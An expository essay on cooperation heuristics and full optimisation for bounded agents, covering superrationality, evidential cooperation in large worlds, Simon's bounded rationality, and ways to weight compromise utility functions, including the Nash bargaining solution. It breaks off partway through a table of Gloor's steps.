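# Cooperation heuristics and full optimisation for agents with limited computation

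## Cooperation, gains from trade and limited computation

Agents with different goals can often all get more of what they want by cooperating than by pursuing their goals separately. In theory, there is a best joint plan for them once they agree on a standard for comparing plans. But finding it takes information and computation, and every real agent, whether a person, a firm or a government, has limited amounts of both. Such an agent can instead follow a simple cooperative rule, which takes little computation to apply but will sometimes be wrong. How much the agent loses by following the rule, and when it should think harder, are questions for decision theory, bargaining theory and the study of bounded rationality, which deals with choice under limited knowledge and computing power.

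### A game with twenty players

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) describes a donation game for 20 players who cannot communicate. Each sends the organiser a single letter, C for "cooperate" or D for "defect". Sending C adds $2 to every other player's payoff, while sending D adds $5 to the sender's payoff only. They play once, and each cares only about their own bank balance.

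| Choices | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 send C | $38 | – |
| 19 send C, one sends D | $36 | $43 |
| One sends C, 19 send D | $0 | $7 |
| All 20 send D | – | $5 |

If *k* of the other 19 players send C, sending C pays 2*k* dollars and sending D pays 2*k* + 5. Defecting, or sending D, pays $5 more whatever *k* is, and game theorists call such an option dominant. Yet if all 20 players take the dominant option, they get $5 each, when they could have had $38 each if all had sent C. Games with this structure are prisoner's dilemmas. In the two-player version in *Metamagical Themas*, by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (1985), two cooperators get $3 each, two defectors get $1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets $5 while the cooperator gets nothing.

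Dollars here represent utility. A utility function gives every outcome a number according to how well it serves an agent's goals, which need not be selfish. An agent's utility may rise with its bank balance or with the number of people who escape poverty. The gains from trade are what each party gets from cooperating beyond what it would get if everyone pursued only their own goals. In the donation game, they are $38 − $5 = $33 for each party.

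An outcome is Pareto optimal if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. Universal defection is not Pareto optimal, since all 20 players would do better under universal cooperation. Universal cooperation is Pareto optimal, but so are some outcomes that divide the gains unequally. If three players defect and 17 cooperate, for example, the three get $39 each and the 17 get $32 each, and no change could help anyone without making at least one of the three worse off. With a fourth defector, the outcome is no longer Pareto optimal, because the defectors get only $37 each and everybody would do better under universal cooperation.

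### Superrationality

Hofstadter thought that good reasoners could reach the cooperative outcome without communicating. For a 1983 column in *Scientific American*, he wrote to twenty friends and offered them real money. Each was to choose a single move, which would be played against each of the other 19 in a two-player prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs just given. Each friend would earn $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

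Hofstadter argues from the symmetry of the situation. The players are all bright, face the same problem and must decide by reasoning alone. If reasoning can settle the choice, it will lead them all to the same one, just as two schoolchildren who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. The only possible outcomes are therefore that everyone cooperates and gets $57 or everyone defects and gets $19. Any player prefers $57, so a rational player cooperates. Hofstadter calls reasoners superrational when they reason this way, count on one another to do so, count on one another to count on it, and so on.

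The natural reply is that the other letters may already be in sealed envelopes, where nothing can change them. Hofstadter accepts this. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 at the last moment revises her belief about what is in everyone else's envelope, without imagining that their answers have changed. A player who reasons their way from D to C should do the same.

Fourteen of the twenty friends defected. They collected $43 each, and the six cooperators got $15 each. The cooperators whose motives Hofstadter reports had mostly not followed his argument either: one tossed a coin, and another did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. The most instructive answer came from Scott Buresh. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, assumed he was typical, and so expected six or seven cooperators. He then worked out that defection would pay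 him about three times as much, and defected. Buresh used his own thinking to predict what the others would do, but did not apply the same reasoning to his final decision to defect. This was a very small experiment on one author's friends, and their replies show only that intelligent people do not find the argument obvious.

A player can't keep the benefit and avoid the cost with a rule such as "everyone cooperates except me", because every other player has an exactly parallel reason to exempt themselves. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who tries it. Dana and the other players exempt themselves for the same reason, and they are all back at $5 each.

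Whether Hofstadter's argument succeeds depends on how a rational agent should evaluate an option. Under evidential decision theory, an agent rates each option by the utility it would expect on learning that it had taken that option, so its choice counts as evidence of what similar players will do. In the donation game it cooperates if sending C raises the number of other cooperators it expects by more than 2.5, because each of them is worth $2 and sending C forgoes $5. Against 19 exact copies, the rise is 19. Under causal decision theory in its standard form, an agent counts only what its choice brings about. One player's letter cannot change what the other 19 do, so *k* is the same whether it sends C or D, and D pays $5 more, even against copies. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, and usually test them on Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has already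 filled a closed box or left it empty, depending on what it predicted the player would choose. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% of professional philosophers gave the causal answer and about 20% the evidential one. Oesterheld finds the case against causal decision theory much the stronger, and adds that superrationality also works under several newer theories.

Even an evidential reasoner may stop cooperating after learning what the other players will probably do. In another of Oesterheld's variants, a postal worker with a nearly perfect record of predicting replies tells a player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. The player's own choice now gives almost no further evidence about the others' choices, so the reason to cooperate disappears. If the postal worker gives every player a prediction like this, nearly everyone defects, and the players end up with less money than if they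 had not heard these accurate predictions. A player who had committed beforehand to cooperate regardless of the prediction would avoid this loss, provided that similar players had done the same.

### Partners out of reach

Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much between people on Earth, because they seldom reason similarly enough and usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. He applies superrationality on a much larger scale. Several theories in physics imply that the universe extends far beyond what we can observe, or that there are many universes. A world that large probably contains many agents who think about such dilemmas much as some humans do but want different things. Evidential cooperation in large worlds, which the earlier texts call multiverse-wide superrationality, is the idea that these agents can cooperate without ever exchanging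 a signal. Each agent gives some weight to the others' goals in its own part of the world, and takes its choice to do so as evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same.

Oesterheld gives the example of an agent that cares only about reducing suffering but lives where little suffering remains. It can reduce suffering further and gain 1 unit of utility by its own values, or it can create something that agents with other values would rate at 100, such as a flourishing society with art and science. Elsewhere, an agent that cares about art has run out of interesting things to make but could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If each does the other's kind of work, both value systems gain much more than if each agent pursues its own goal. The link between any two such agents' decisions can be very weak if there are enough agents. If a billion agents are each 1% more likely to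 cooperate given that this one does, it can expect 10 million additional cooperators. This calculation assumes that the agents' decisions are correlated, which is open to doubt.

*Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, a post from the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), explains that an agent in this scheme should follow its comparative advantage and benefit whichever value system it is best placed to benefit. It should expect that those best placed to benefit its own values will do so, though these need not be the agents it helps. It can also work on aims that many value systems share, even if none of them puts those aims first. Unlike the parties in acausal trade, a related idea, it does not have to simulate its partners, because its own decision serves as its prediction of what relevantly similar reasoners will decide.

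The main difference from the donation game is how much work cooperation takes. The 20 players could cooperate by sending a letter, but an agent in a large universe has to work out what distant agents value, how much weight to give each of them, and which of its possible actions would best serve the resulting mixture. Oesterheld argues that all cooperators should maximise one weighted sum of their utility functions, a compromise utility function, but an agent that accepts this aim still has to find the actions that achieve it. Full optimisation means finding and carrying out the joint plan that is best by such a standard, however much computation that takes. Oesterheld also offers a rule that requires much less computation, which is to help others' goals whenever doing so benefits them far more than it sets back one's own. This is a cooperation heuristic, a simple rule that approximates the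 cooperative optimum without computing it.

### Agents that cannot compute the optimum

This problem also arises between partners in the same city. In 1934–35 Herbert Simon studied the public playgrounds of Milwaukee, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on what the programme was for, and neither appeared to be trying to expand his own power, yet they constantly quarrelled over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. In textbook economics, they would compare what one more dollar would achieve in each use. According to Simon's Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), they could not, because nobody had a way to measure those returns. Instead, each judged spending by a goal he could see. One saw a playground as a green space, and the other saw it as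 a place where children play with adult help. Simon adds that self-interest can influence which substitute goals people choose.

Economists of the time generally assumed away such difficulties. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon lists what their "economic man" must do. He must attach a definite payoff to every possible outcome, rank all the payoffs consistently, and know what will follow from each option, or at least how probable each result is. Simon found "a complete lack of evidence" that people perform these computations in choices of any complexity. He proposed treating limits on computation as part of the definition of the problem, just like limits on how fast an organism can run. A bounded agent is one with such limits, whether of time, memory, information or computing power. *Rationality, bounded* (Simon, 2008) defines bounded rationality as rational choice that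 takes these limits of knowledge and computational capacity into account.

His best-known account of how such an agent chooses is satisficing. The agent forms an aspiration, a level that would be good enough, then searches through options one at a time and takes the first that reaches it. Someone selling a house might settle on $15,000 as acceptable and accept the first offer at or above it, without estimating the whole distribution of future offers. With experience, aspirations rise where good options are plentiful and fall where they are scarce. Satisficing can greatly reduce the work of choosing. Simon tried a search of this general kind on two chess positions. Looking sixteen moves ahead, eight by each side, there were roughly 10<sup>24</sup> legal continuations, and he needed to examine fewer than 100. This comparison measures the reduction in work but doesn't show how good the resulting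 moves were.

Another way to save computation is to simplify the problem until its optimum is easy to find. Simon and three colleagues did this for factories that had to set production levels under uncertain demand. They assumed that all costs were quadratic, which turned a nearly intractable calculation into a simple linear rule that needed only expected sales. The answer was optimal for the simplified problem and, with luck, good in the real world. In his lecture, Simon counts this as satisficing too, and says neither approach is better in general. The choice matters for cooperation because an agent can either look for an acceptable deal among real partners or calculate an ideal deal among crudely modelled ones.

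These methods rest on a distinction between two meanings of "rational". In *From substantive to procedural rationality*, Simon calls behaviour substantively rational when it is appropriate to given goals under given conditions, and procedurally rational when it results from appropriate deliberation. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities. Only the shortest route is substantively rational (barring ties), but there are about 6 × 10<sup>16</sup> routes, too many for him to check them all. He can instead use an efficient method for finding a good route. Simon concludes that there is no point in prescribing a best solution if no procedure can find it with an acceptable amount of computation.

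Optimisation is harder when several agents have their own goals. When a few firms supply a market, the most profitable output for each depends on what the others produce, so a firm's best choice is undefined without an assumption about how the others decide. Extra reasoning can also do harm. Hofstadter describes a dilemma devised by the mathematician Bob Wolf, in which 20 people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who pushes gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining looks like the obvious choice until a player reflects that someone might waver, that everyone else must be having the same thought, and that this makes a push even more likely. Hofstadter suspected that a group of "amiable slowpokes" might collect the $1,000 more reliably than a group of sharp logicians. This is a conjecture about a thought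 experiment, but it casts doubt on the assumption that more computation always produces more cooperation.

### A standard and a procedure

The best joint plan may still be useful as an ideal even if agents cannot find it. Moral philosophers have discussed a similar problem with act-consequentialism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines as the claim that an act is morally right if and only if it maximises the good. Critics objected that nobody could apply this test in practice. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, replied that they had confused an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for making decisions. The theory can correctly describe what makes acts right even if it is hopeless as a decision procedure.

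Hooker (2020) explains in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics* why nearly all consequentialists now accept some version of this. To calculate the expected value of every option, an agent needs to know what the options are, what might follow from each, how good or bad that would be, and how likely. The agent cannot find out some of this, and some is not worth the time and effort of finding out. Hooker imagines choosing between two cheap bicycles for the journey to work. If he spends months on research and walks in the meantime, which takes an extra 45 minutes a day, he loses more than he could gain from the better bicycle. People also make mistakes, especially in a hurry, and tend to underestimate how much the things that suit them harm others.

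His last reason would hold even if calculation were accurate and took no effort, so long as people suspected one another of bias. If everyone knew that others would break a promise whenever they had convinced themselves it was for the best, few would trust a promise, and people would put into protecting themselves what they might have gained by cooperating. Being known to follow rules against lying, stealing and promise-breaking is therefore valuable, and people would lose that value if they calculated case by case.

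Hooker sees a difficulty in prescribing rules for deciding while denying them any part in what makes acts right, since the two can conflict. A cooperator who decides by rule faces the same problem, because the rule will sometimes pick an act that falls short of its own standard. The cooperator still needs full optimisation as a standard for measuring how far short the rule falls, even if it never tries to optimise fully.

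The comparison can now take a definite form. Let *B* be the computation that each agent can afford, and consider every decision procedure that costs no more than *B* to run. If the agents use procedure *p*, party *i* ends up with utility *u<sub>i</sub>*(*p*). Let *d<sub>i</sub>* be what it would have had if everyone had pursued only their own goals. Its gain is then

*g<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) = *u<sub>i</sub>*(*p*) − *d<sub>i</sub>*.

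Each party has its own gain, and a procedure that raises some parties' gains may lower others'. In the donation game, "always send C" takes almost no computation and gives all 20 players a gain of $33. A rule that lets three named players defect takes just as little computation and also leads to a Pareto optimal outcome, but those three gain $34 each and the other 17 gain only $27 each. The question is therefore which procedure yields the most from cooperation within a given budget of computation, and for whom.

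## What full cooperative optimisation asks an agent to maximise

A cooperation heuristic approximates an ideal that is easiest to state when all the agents are in the same position, because then there is one obvious way to share the gains.

### Agents in identical positions

Oesterheld calculates the value of cooperation for *n* agents whose decisions correlate perfectly, so they all make the same choice. They have different goals, and serving one agent's goals neither helps nor hinders the others'. Each agent can produce either *b*<sub>own</sub> units of utility for itself or *b*<sub>other</sub> units for each of *k* agents picked at random from the *n*.

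If an agent serves itself, so do all the others, and it ends up with *b*<sub>own</sub>. If it helps, all *n* agents help, and each of them has a *k*/*n* chance of picking it as a beneficiary. It can then expect

*n* × (*k*/*n*) × *b*<sub>other</sub> = *k* *b*<sub>other</sub>,

so it does better by helping whenever *k* *b*<sub>other</sub> > *b*<sub>own</sub>. In the donation game, the comparison is $38 against $5. With a single beneficiary, an agent should help as soon as the beneficiary would gain more than the agent would gain by serving itself. Its own goals get no priority. Nor does it matter how many agents outside the group defect, since they do so whatever this agent chooses.

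Real correlations would be much weaker. Suppose that an agent's decision to help makes each of the others more likely to help by only a small probability *c*. The agent gives up *b*<sub>own</sub> for certain and expects roughly *c* *k* *b*<sub>other</sub> in return, so a correlation of 1% makes the condition 100 times harder to meet. Oesterheld nevertheless expects many weak correlations to have much the same implications as a few strong ones. That is true if many agents share each set of values. When *m* agents share the same values, one agent's decision to help is also evidence that its *m* − 1 allies elsewhere are giving up *b*<sub>own</sub>, so the expected cost grows along with the expected benefit. The condition becomes

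*c* *m* *k* *b*<sub>other</sub> > [1 + *c*(*m* − 1)] *b*<sub>own</sub>,

and once *c* × *m* is large, this is almost the same as *k* *b*<sub>other</sub> > *b*<sub>own</sub>.

### From equal positions to a weighted sum

Few cases are this symmetrical. In another of Oesterheld's examples, three players with strongly correlated decisions own some cake and can send each other pieces, but cannot communicate. Player 1 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry, player 2 likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla, and player 3 likes them equally. Player 1 has one cake of each flavour, player 2 has three vanilla cakes and player 3 has one strawberry cake. If each player counts a cake of the less-liked flavour as 1 unit, they start with utilities of 3, 3 and 1. If they redistributed the cakes so that player 1 had three vanilla, player 2 had one strawberry and player 3 had one of each, their utilities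 would be 6, 4 and 2. Everyone would gain from this division, but also from many others, and the players can no longer use symmetry to choose one.

In principle, each player could work out the expected utility of every parcel it might send, given what sending it indicates about the other players. But player 1 would find it very hard to work out what sending half a strawberry cake indicates about a player with different tastes and cakes. Oesterheld therefore replaces this calculation with a shared target, the compromise utility function *u*\*. The players look for the combination of actions with the highest expected *u*\*, and each carries out its own part.

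A theorem from welfare economics narrows down what *u*\* can look like. It goes back to Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. Assume that every party, and *u*\* too, values a lottery at the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Assume also that whenever every party likes one lottery at least as much as another, *u*\* rates it at least as highly. Then, apart from an arbitrary choice of scale and zero point,

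*u*\* = *λ*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>2</sub> + … + *λ<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n</sub>*,

where none of the weights *λ<sub>i</sub>* needs to be negative.

Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which later authors repaired, but the idea is simple. If every party is indifferent between two lotteries, *u*\* must have the same expected value for both, so that value can depend only on the list of the parties' expected utilities. A half-and-half mixture of two lotteries puts each party's expected utility halfway between its values for the two, and the expected value of *u*\* must also be halfway. A function of the parties' expected utilities that behaves this way for all mixtures is a weighted sum of them plus a constant.

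A bounded agent may not manage to respect unanimity exactly. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) shows that an agent whose lapses are small still approximately maximises a weighted sum. Suppose that whenever everyone likes one option at least as much as another, *u*\* rates the first no more than *ε* below the second. Then some weighted sum stays within *ε*/2 of *u*\* everywhere.

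However, the theorem does not specify the weights, so an agent that gives its own utility function a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0 satisfies it.

### Why everyone needs the same weights

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) illustrates the problem with two people. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can divide their units between Alice's goals and Bob's. Alice's utility is the total number of units spent on her goals. Bob's utility has diminishing returns. If Alice spends *a* units on his goals and he spends *b*, his utility is √(2*a*) + √(2*b*). If they each spend everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.16.

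They can both do better. If Alice spends 0.5 on Bob, he gains 1 unit of utility. If he then moves 2 units of the resource from himself to Alice, he loses only about 0.71. Alice ends up with 11.5 and Bob with about 3.45.

No such improvements remain when a little more spending on Bob does him as much good whether it comes from Alice or from himself. Otherwise, they could shift some of the spending on Bob to whichever of them helps him more per unit, keep the total spent on Alice fixed, and make him better off without making her worse off. An extra unit from Alice adds utility at a rate of 1/√(2*a*), and an extra unit from Bob at a rate of 1/√(2*b*), so *a* and *b* must be equal. On the part of the Pareto frontier that matters here, each therefore spends the same amount *t* on Bob. Alice gets 15 − 2*t*, and Bob gets 2√(2*t*). Both prefer the deal to no deal when *t* is between 1.25 and 2.5.

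Now suppose that each maximises a weighted sum in which Alice's utility has a weight of 1 and Bob's has a weight of *w*. Each should keep spending on Bob until *w*/√(2*t*) has fallen to 1, which gives *t* = *w*<sup>2</sup>/2. If Alice and Bob use different values of *w*, they spend different amounts on him and miss the frontier. Treutlein proves this more generally: when the parties contribute separately to one another's utility and can vary their contributions smoothly, the outcome is Pareto optimal only if they all maximise the same weighted sum. (Where the options have sharp corners, slightly different weights can still lead to the right choice.)

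Oesterheld had argued for the same conclusion without a general proof. In his example, two agents each have to choose at some point between *x* units of utility for themselves and a slightly larger amount, *x* + *ε*, for the other. If both give their own utility a little extra weight, they may both take *x* and end up with *ε* less than they could have had. This rules out a compromise in which each agent favours itself, but not one in which they all favour the same agent.

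Alice can also carry out her part without knowing what Bob is doing, because their utilities are additively separable. This means that each party's utility is a sum of terms, each of which depends on only one agent's action:

*u<sub>i</sub>*(*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a<sub>n</sub>*) = *u<sub>i,1</sub>*(*a*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *u<sub>i,n</sub>*(*a<sub>n</sub>*).

A weighted sum of such functions is also separable. Agent *j*'s action affects only the terms *λ*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>1,*j*</sub>(*a<sub>j</sub>*) + … + *λ<sub>n</sub>u<sub>n,j</sub>*(*a<sub>j</sub>*), so if every agent maximises the sum of its own terms, together they maximise *u*\*.

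Separability is a strong assumption in most of game theory, where players' actions constantly affect each other's outcomes. Oesterheld finds it more natural for agents in parts of the universe that cannot affect one another. Even there, it excludes some values. An agent might want at least one proof of a theorem to exist somewhere but see no value in duplicates, so the value of finding a proof would depend on whether anyone else had found one. Separability also excludes caring about average wellbeing across the whole universe, for a similar reason.

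Separability is even the source of Alice and Bob's gains. Bob's returns diminish separately for each agent's spending, so he benefits from having two sources. If his returns instead diminished with total spending, so that his utility were √(2(*a* + *b*)), a unit from Alice would only replace a unit of his own, and the two would have nothing to trade.

Agents with separable utilities may still need to coordinate. Treutlein describes two agents who can each trade one party's utility for the other's at a constant one-for-one rate. Their best joint plan gives each party 1 unit more than the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they don't cooperate. But many pairs of actions add up to that plan. If the agents choose from different pairs, with one picking (2, −1) and the other (0.5, 0.5), the total is (2.5, −0.5). This outcome is still Pareto optimal, but the second party is worse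 off than without cooperation. This cannot happen if the frontier curves everywhere, and Treutlein expects such exact ties to be rare in practice.

### Setting the weights

The simplest idea is to give everyone equal weight, but the units of a utility function are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Bob's numbers by 100 describes exactly the same preferences, yet it gives him 100 times as much influence over an unweighted sum. Some further principle has to fix the scale. For Alice and Bob, the main candidates give these results:

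| How the weights are set | Bob's weight, *w* | Each spends on Bob, *t* | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | – | – | 10.00 | 3.16 |
| Equal weights in the given units | 1.00 | 0.50 | 14.00 | 2.00 |
| Range normalisation | 1.96 | 1.93 | 11.14 | 3.93 |
| Variance normalisation | 2.50 | 3.13 | 8.75 | 5.00 |
| Equal gains in the given units | 2.03 | 2.05 | 10.89 | 4.05 |
| Nash bargaining solution | 1.92 | 1.85 | 11.31 | 3.84 |

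Range normalisation rescales each utility function so that the worst possible outcome counts as 0 and the best as 1. Alice's utility can vary from 0 to 15 and Bob's from 0 to about 7.63, so one unit of Bob's utility counts as much as 15/7.63, or 1.96, units of Alice's. Both of them gain here, but only because their resources are not too unequal. Oesterheld objects that a millionaire who made such a compromise with a beggar would devote half of her resources to his wishes and get little in return. Similarly, if Alice had 100 units of resources instead of 10, she would have to spend about 18.4 on Bob under range normalisation, while Bob would spend all 5 of his on himself. She would be left with 81.6.

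The shape of an agent's preferences also affects how much influence range normalisation gives it. Oesterheld compares an agent that strongly wants one rarely attainable outcome with an agent that only divides outcomes into good and bad. Most decisions move the first agent's normalised utility by a tiny fraction of a unit, while the second agent often has a whole unit at stake, so the compromise nearly always serves the second.

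MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, make the same complaint about a person unsure which moral theory is right. Their character Sophie is 99% confident in a utilitarian theory whose scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives, and 1% confident in a theory that forbids lying absolutely. Range normalisation makes one lie as bad on the absolutist theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one, so Sophie must not lie to a murderer at her door even to save her family.

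They propose that theories in which a person has equal confidence should have equal say over her decisions, and conclude tentatively that variance normalisation achieves this best. This method rescales the utility functions so that they all have the same variance across the options. Applying it requires a probability for each option, and the figures in the table treat every division of Alice's and Bob's budgets as equally likely.

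Treutlein objects that a party may do worse under such a scheme than with no deal, and a rational party will then refuse to take part. In Treutlein's example, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to spare player 2 a loss of 3. Player 2's best action for itself is already the best one for player 1, so player 2 has nothing to offer in return. Because the two utility functions have the same variance, the normalised sum is highest when player 1 makes the sacrifice. The same problem arises for Alice and Bob, who have plenty to trade. Variance normalisation leaves Alice with 8.75, when she could have had 10 on her own, so a defender of the method cannot answer the objection just by saying that players 1 and 2 should not have been trading.

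I think the two sides want different things from a normalisation. <br>

Parties to a deal can walk away from it, and a fair share of influence over the deal is no use to Alice if it leaves her worse off. It makes more sense to ask about fair shares of influence when one person is weighing rival moral theories, because the theories have no option of leaving.

Oesterheld suggests choosing the weights so that every party expects the same gain from adopting *u*\*. This condition also depends on units. In the units given, Alice and Bob each gain 0.89. If Bob's numbers were ten times as large, equal gains would require *t* to be about 1.43, and most of the benefit would go to Alice. But a poor choice of units does less harm here than in an unweighted sum, because both still gain something.

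The condition also needs a more exact statement. Oesterheld is unsure whether to compare full cooperation with no cooperation or with cooperation among everyone except the agent in question. He also thinks that parties who bring more resources should perhaps gain more. In some cases, no weights satisfy the condition. In the cake example, utility is proportional to the amount of cake, so maximising a weighted sum gives all the strawberry cake to the player with the highest weighted value for it, and likewise all the vanilla. At least one of the three players therefore gets nothing, unless there are exact ties. With weights of 2, 1 and 4, the division that gives the players 6, 4 and 2 maximises the weighted sum, but so does giving every cake to player 3.

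Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, apply range normalisation only to deals that leave nobody worse off than the disagreement point. They measure each party's gain as a fraction of the largest gain it could get from any such deal, and the best deal has the highest sum of these fractions. For Alice and Bob, this gives a *t* of about 1.82. Nobody can lose under this rule, although a party may gain nothing.

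### The Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein prefers to pick the outcome directly and work out the weights afterwards. The leading candidate comes from the mathematician John Nash. The Nash bargaining solution is the outcome that maximises the Nash product, the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point:

(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) × (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>) × … × (*u<sub>n</sub>* − *d<sub>n</sub>*),

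among outcomes that leave nobody below that point. On the frontier, √(2*t*) equals *w*, so Alice's gain is 5 − *w*<sup>2</sup> and Bob's is 2*w* − √10. Their product is highest when 3*w*<sup>2</sup> − √10*w* − 5 = 0, which gives *w* ≈ 1.92 and *t* ≈ 1.85. Alice spends 1.85 of her 10 units on Bob, and he spends 3.15 of his 5 on her. She gets about 11.31 and he gets about 3.84, so their gains are 1.31 and 0.68 and the Nash product is about 0.890.

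The weight of 1.92 equals the ratio of Alice's gain to Bob's because the Nash solution maximises the product of their gains. At that maximum, a small change that raises one gain by 1% must lower the other by 1%, so the weights that support the solution are inversely proportional to the gains. The two gains are therefore equal when measured in the units these weights define. This means the Nash solution satisfies a version of Oesterheld's condition and supplies the units that the condition lacked. Once Alice and Bob know the weight, each can maximise their own part of *u*\* without considering the product.

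Nash derived the solution from a few requirements. The outcome should be Pareto optimal, and it should not depend on the units or zero points of the utility functions, or on the parties' names. If some outcomes that the parties would not have chosen become unavailable, the choice should stay the same, which is called independence of irrelevant alternatives. The two-party case shows why these requirements lead to the product. We can set the disagreement point to (0, 0) and rescale the utilities so that the outcome with the highest product is (1, 1). If the set of possible outcomes is convex, as it is when the parties can use lotteries, all of it must lie on or below the line *u*<sub>1</sub> + *u*<sub>2</sub> = 2, since otherwise some outcome near (1, 1) would have a higher product. In the full triangle below that line, the parties' positions are symmetrical, so the only Pareto optimal choice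 that doesn't depend on their names is (1, 1). By independence of irrelevant alternatives, they must also choose (1, 1) when only the original set is available.

Nakada (2025) notes in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* that economists have criticised the independence requirement from several directions. The best-known rival to the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, drops this requirement and gives both parties the same fraction of the largest gain each could get. If that largest gain is calculated only over deals both would accept, it recommends almost the same *t* for Alice and Bob as the Nash solution, 1.848 instead of 1.846. The two solutions can differ more when several parties share a goal. In a case Treutlein considers, two parties with identical utility functions bargain with a third over one unit of surplus, and the shared goal gets half of it under the Kalai–Smorodinsky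 solution but two thirds under the Nash solution.

The dispute matters less if the parties have plenty of something like money. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that when Alice and Bob can both afford to pay for any move along the frontier, the frontier becomes a straight line. Under both solutions, they then maximise the total surplus and split it equally.

Peitler and Schlag raise a more fundamental objection. Suppose the only possible agreements are (1, 0), (0, 1) and lotteries between them, and failing to agree gives (0, 0). The Nash solution is a fair coin toss, worth 0.5 to each party. An arbitrator who ranks outcomes by the Nash product must therefore strictly prefer the coin toss to both of the outcomes it can produce. This is inconsistent with Harsanyi's theorem, which assumes utility functions under which a lottery is never worth more than its best outcome. The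 corresponding weighted sum, with equal weights, gives the toss and the two certain outcomes the same value. So an agent can use the Nash product to set the weights and then maximise the weighted sum, but where the frontier is straight, maximising the sum does not single out the fair division.

Agents who cannot communicate also need a solution that others are likely to think of. Treutlein argues that the Nash solution is a good candidate for such a focal point. It is simple, and it follows from several different sets of requirements and from models in which impatient parties take turns making offers. Searches of the academic literature also find more than ten times as many papers on it as on its main rival, though Treutlein admits that this may be partly because Nash is famous and his solution came first.

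### What happens without a deal

So far the disagreement point has been taken as given. The natural choice is the outcome in which every party pursues its own goals. But if the parties know that the disagreement point will affect the deal, they have an incentive to change it. Treutlein gives an example with two players who get 3 each if they do not cooperate. With that outcome as the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives them 4 each. But player 2 can also threaten an action that would leave player 1 with −3 and player 2 with 2 if they failed to agree. With the threat as the disagreement point, the solution gives player 2 4.75 and player 1 only 2.5, which is less than the 3 player 1 would get with neither the threat nor the deal.

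Nash proposed using the disagreement point that results when both sides choose their threats optimally. This assumes that each side can commit to carrying out a threat that would harm itself too, and it rewards coercion. Treutlein doubts that threats should count between agents who never bargain, but treats the question as open.

Smaller groups can also reject a deal that benefits everyone. In another of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each on their own, and the Nash solution gives players 1 and 2 about 4.33 each and player 3 about 5.67. Player 3 gains the most despite contributing the least, since it can do little for the other two. Players 1 and 2 could get 5 each by cooperating without player 3, so they have good reason to leave.

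Sometimes every deal that improves on the natural disagreement point gives some group a reason to break away. Suppose players 1 and 2 get 5 each when they pursue their separate goals, and player 3 happens to benefit and gets 15. If players 1 and 2 pursue a shared goal instead, they get 8 each, but player 3 gets only 5. No outcome gives the first two at least 8 each and player 3 at least 15, so any deal that protects player 3's 15 gives the other two a reason to break away. Treutlein suggests setting each party's disagreement payoff at the best it could get by itself if the others formed whatever groups were worst for it, provided those groups cooperated efficiently and made no threats. Player 3's disagreement payoff would then be 5.

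It also matters when the parties measure their gains. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each control a cake machine. The machines will make either only strawberry cakes or only vanilla, with equal probability. One agent values a strawberry cake at 2 units and a vanilla cake at 1, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can send one cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other. Each agent expects 1.5 units if both keep their own cakes, 1.8 if they always send cakes to each other, and 2.2 if they agree to send everything to whoever prefers the flavour. Once they learn that the machines make vanilla, however, the strawberry lover gets nothing from this last agreement and would have had a cake without it. Oesterheld concludes that agents should commit to the weights before they learn such facts. Treutlein replies that early commitment does not solve the problem of a normalisation that leaves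 someone worse off, because agents have some expectations even at the outset, and a party that already expects to lose will not commit.

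## What it takes to compute the optimum

Alice and Bob could find their best deal by solving a quadratic equation. There were only two of them, each had one decision to make, and they knew each other's budgets and utility functions. An agent that wants to cooperate with everyone who reasons as it does has a much harder task.

### Gloor's idealised procedure

In CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, Lukas Gloor describes what an ideal reasoner would do with unlimited time and resources. It would find the compromise utility function whose weights give all superrational cooperators the same expected gain, and then maximise it. Gloor finds setting the weights "extremely complicated" and breaks it into five steps, in which an intervention is any project that serves some value system:

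| Step | What the agent does | What it would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Lists all the value systems and ranks promising interventions for each, in every situation a cooperator might be in | Who the cooperators are, what they value, and what each intervention would achieve |
| 2.2 | Replaces interventions with packages that several value systems all prefer | How much each value system gains or loses from each change |
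| 2.3 | Builds a preliminary weighted sum | How common each value system is, and how influential its proponents are |
| 2.4 | Predicts what partly irrational cooperators will do when they try to follow this sum, and totals the results for each value system | Everyone's opportunities, abilities and typical mistakes |
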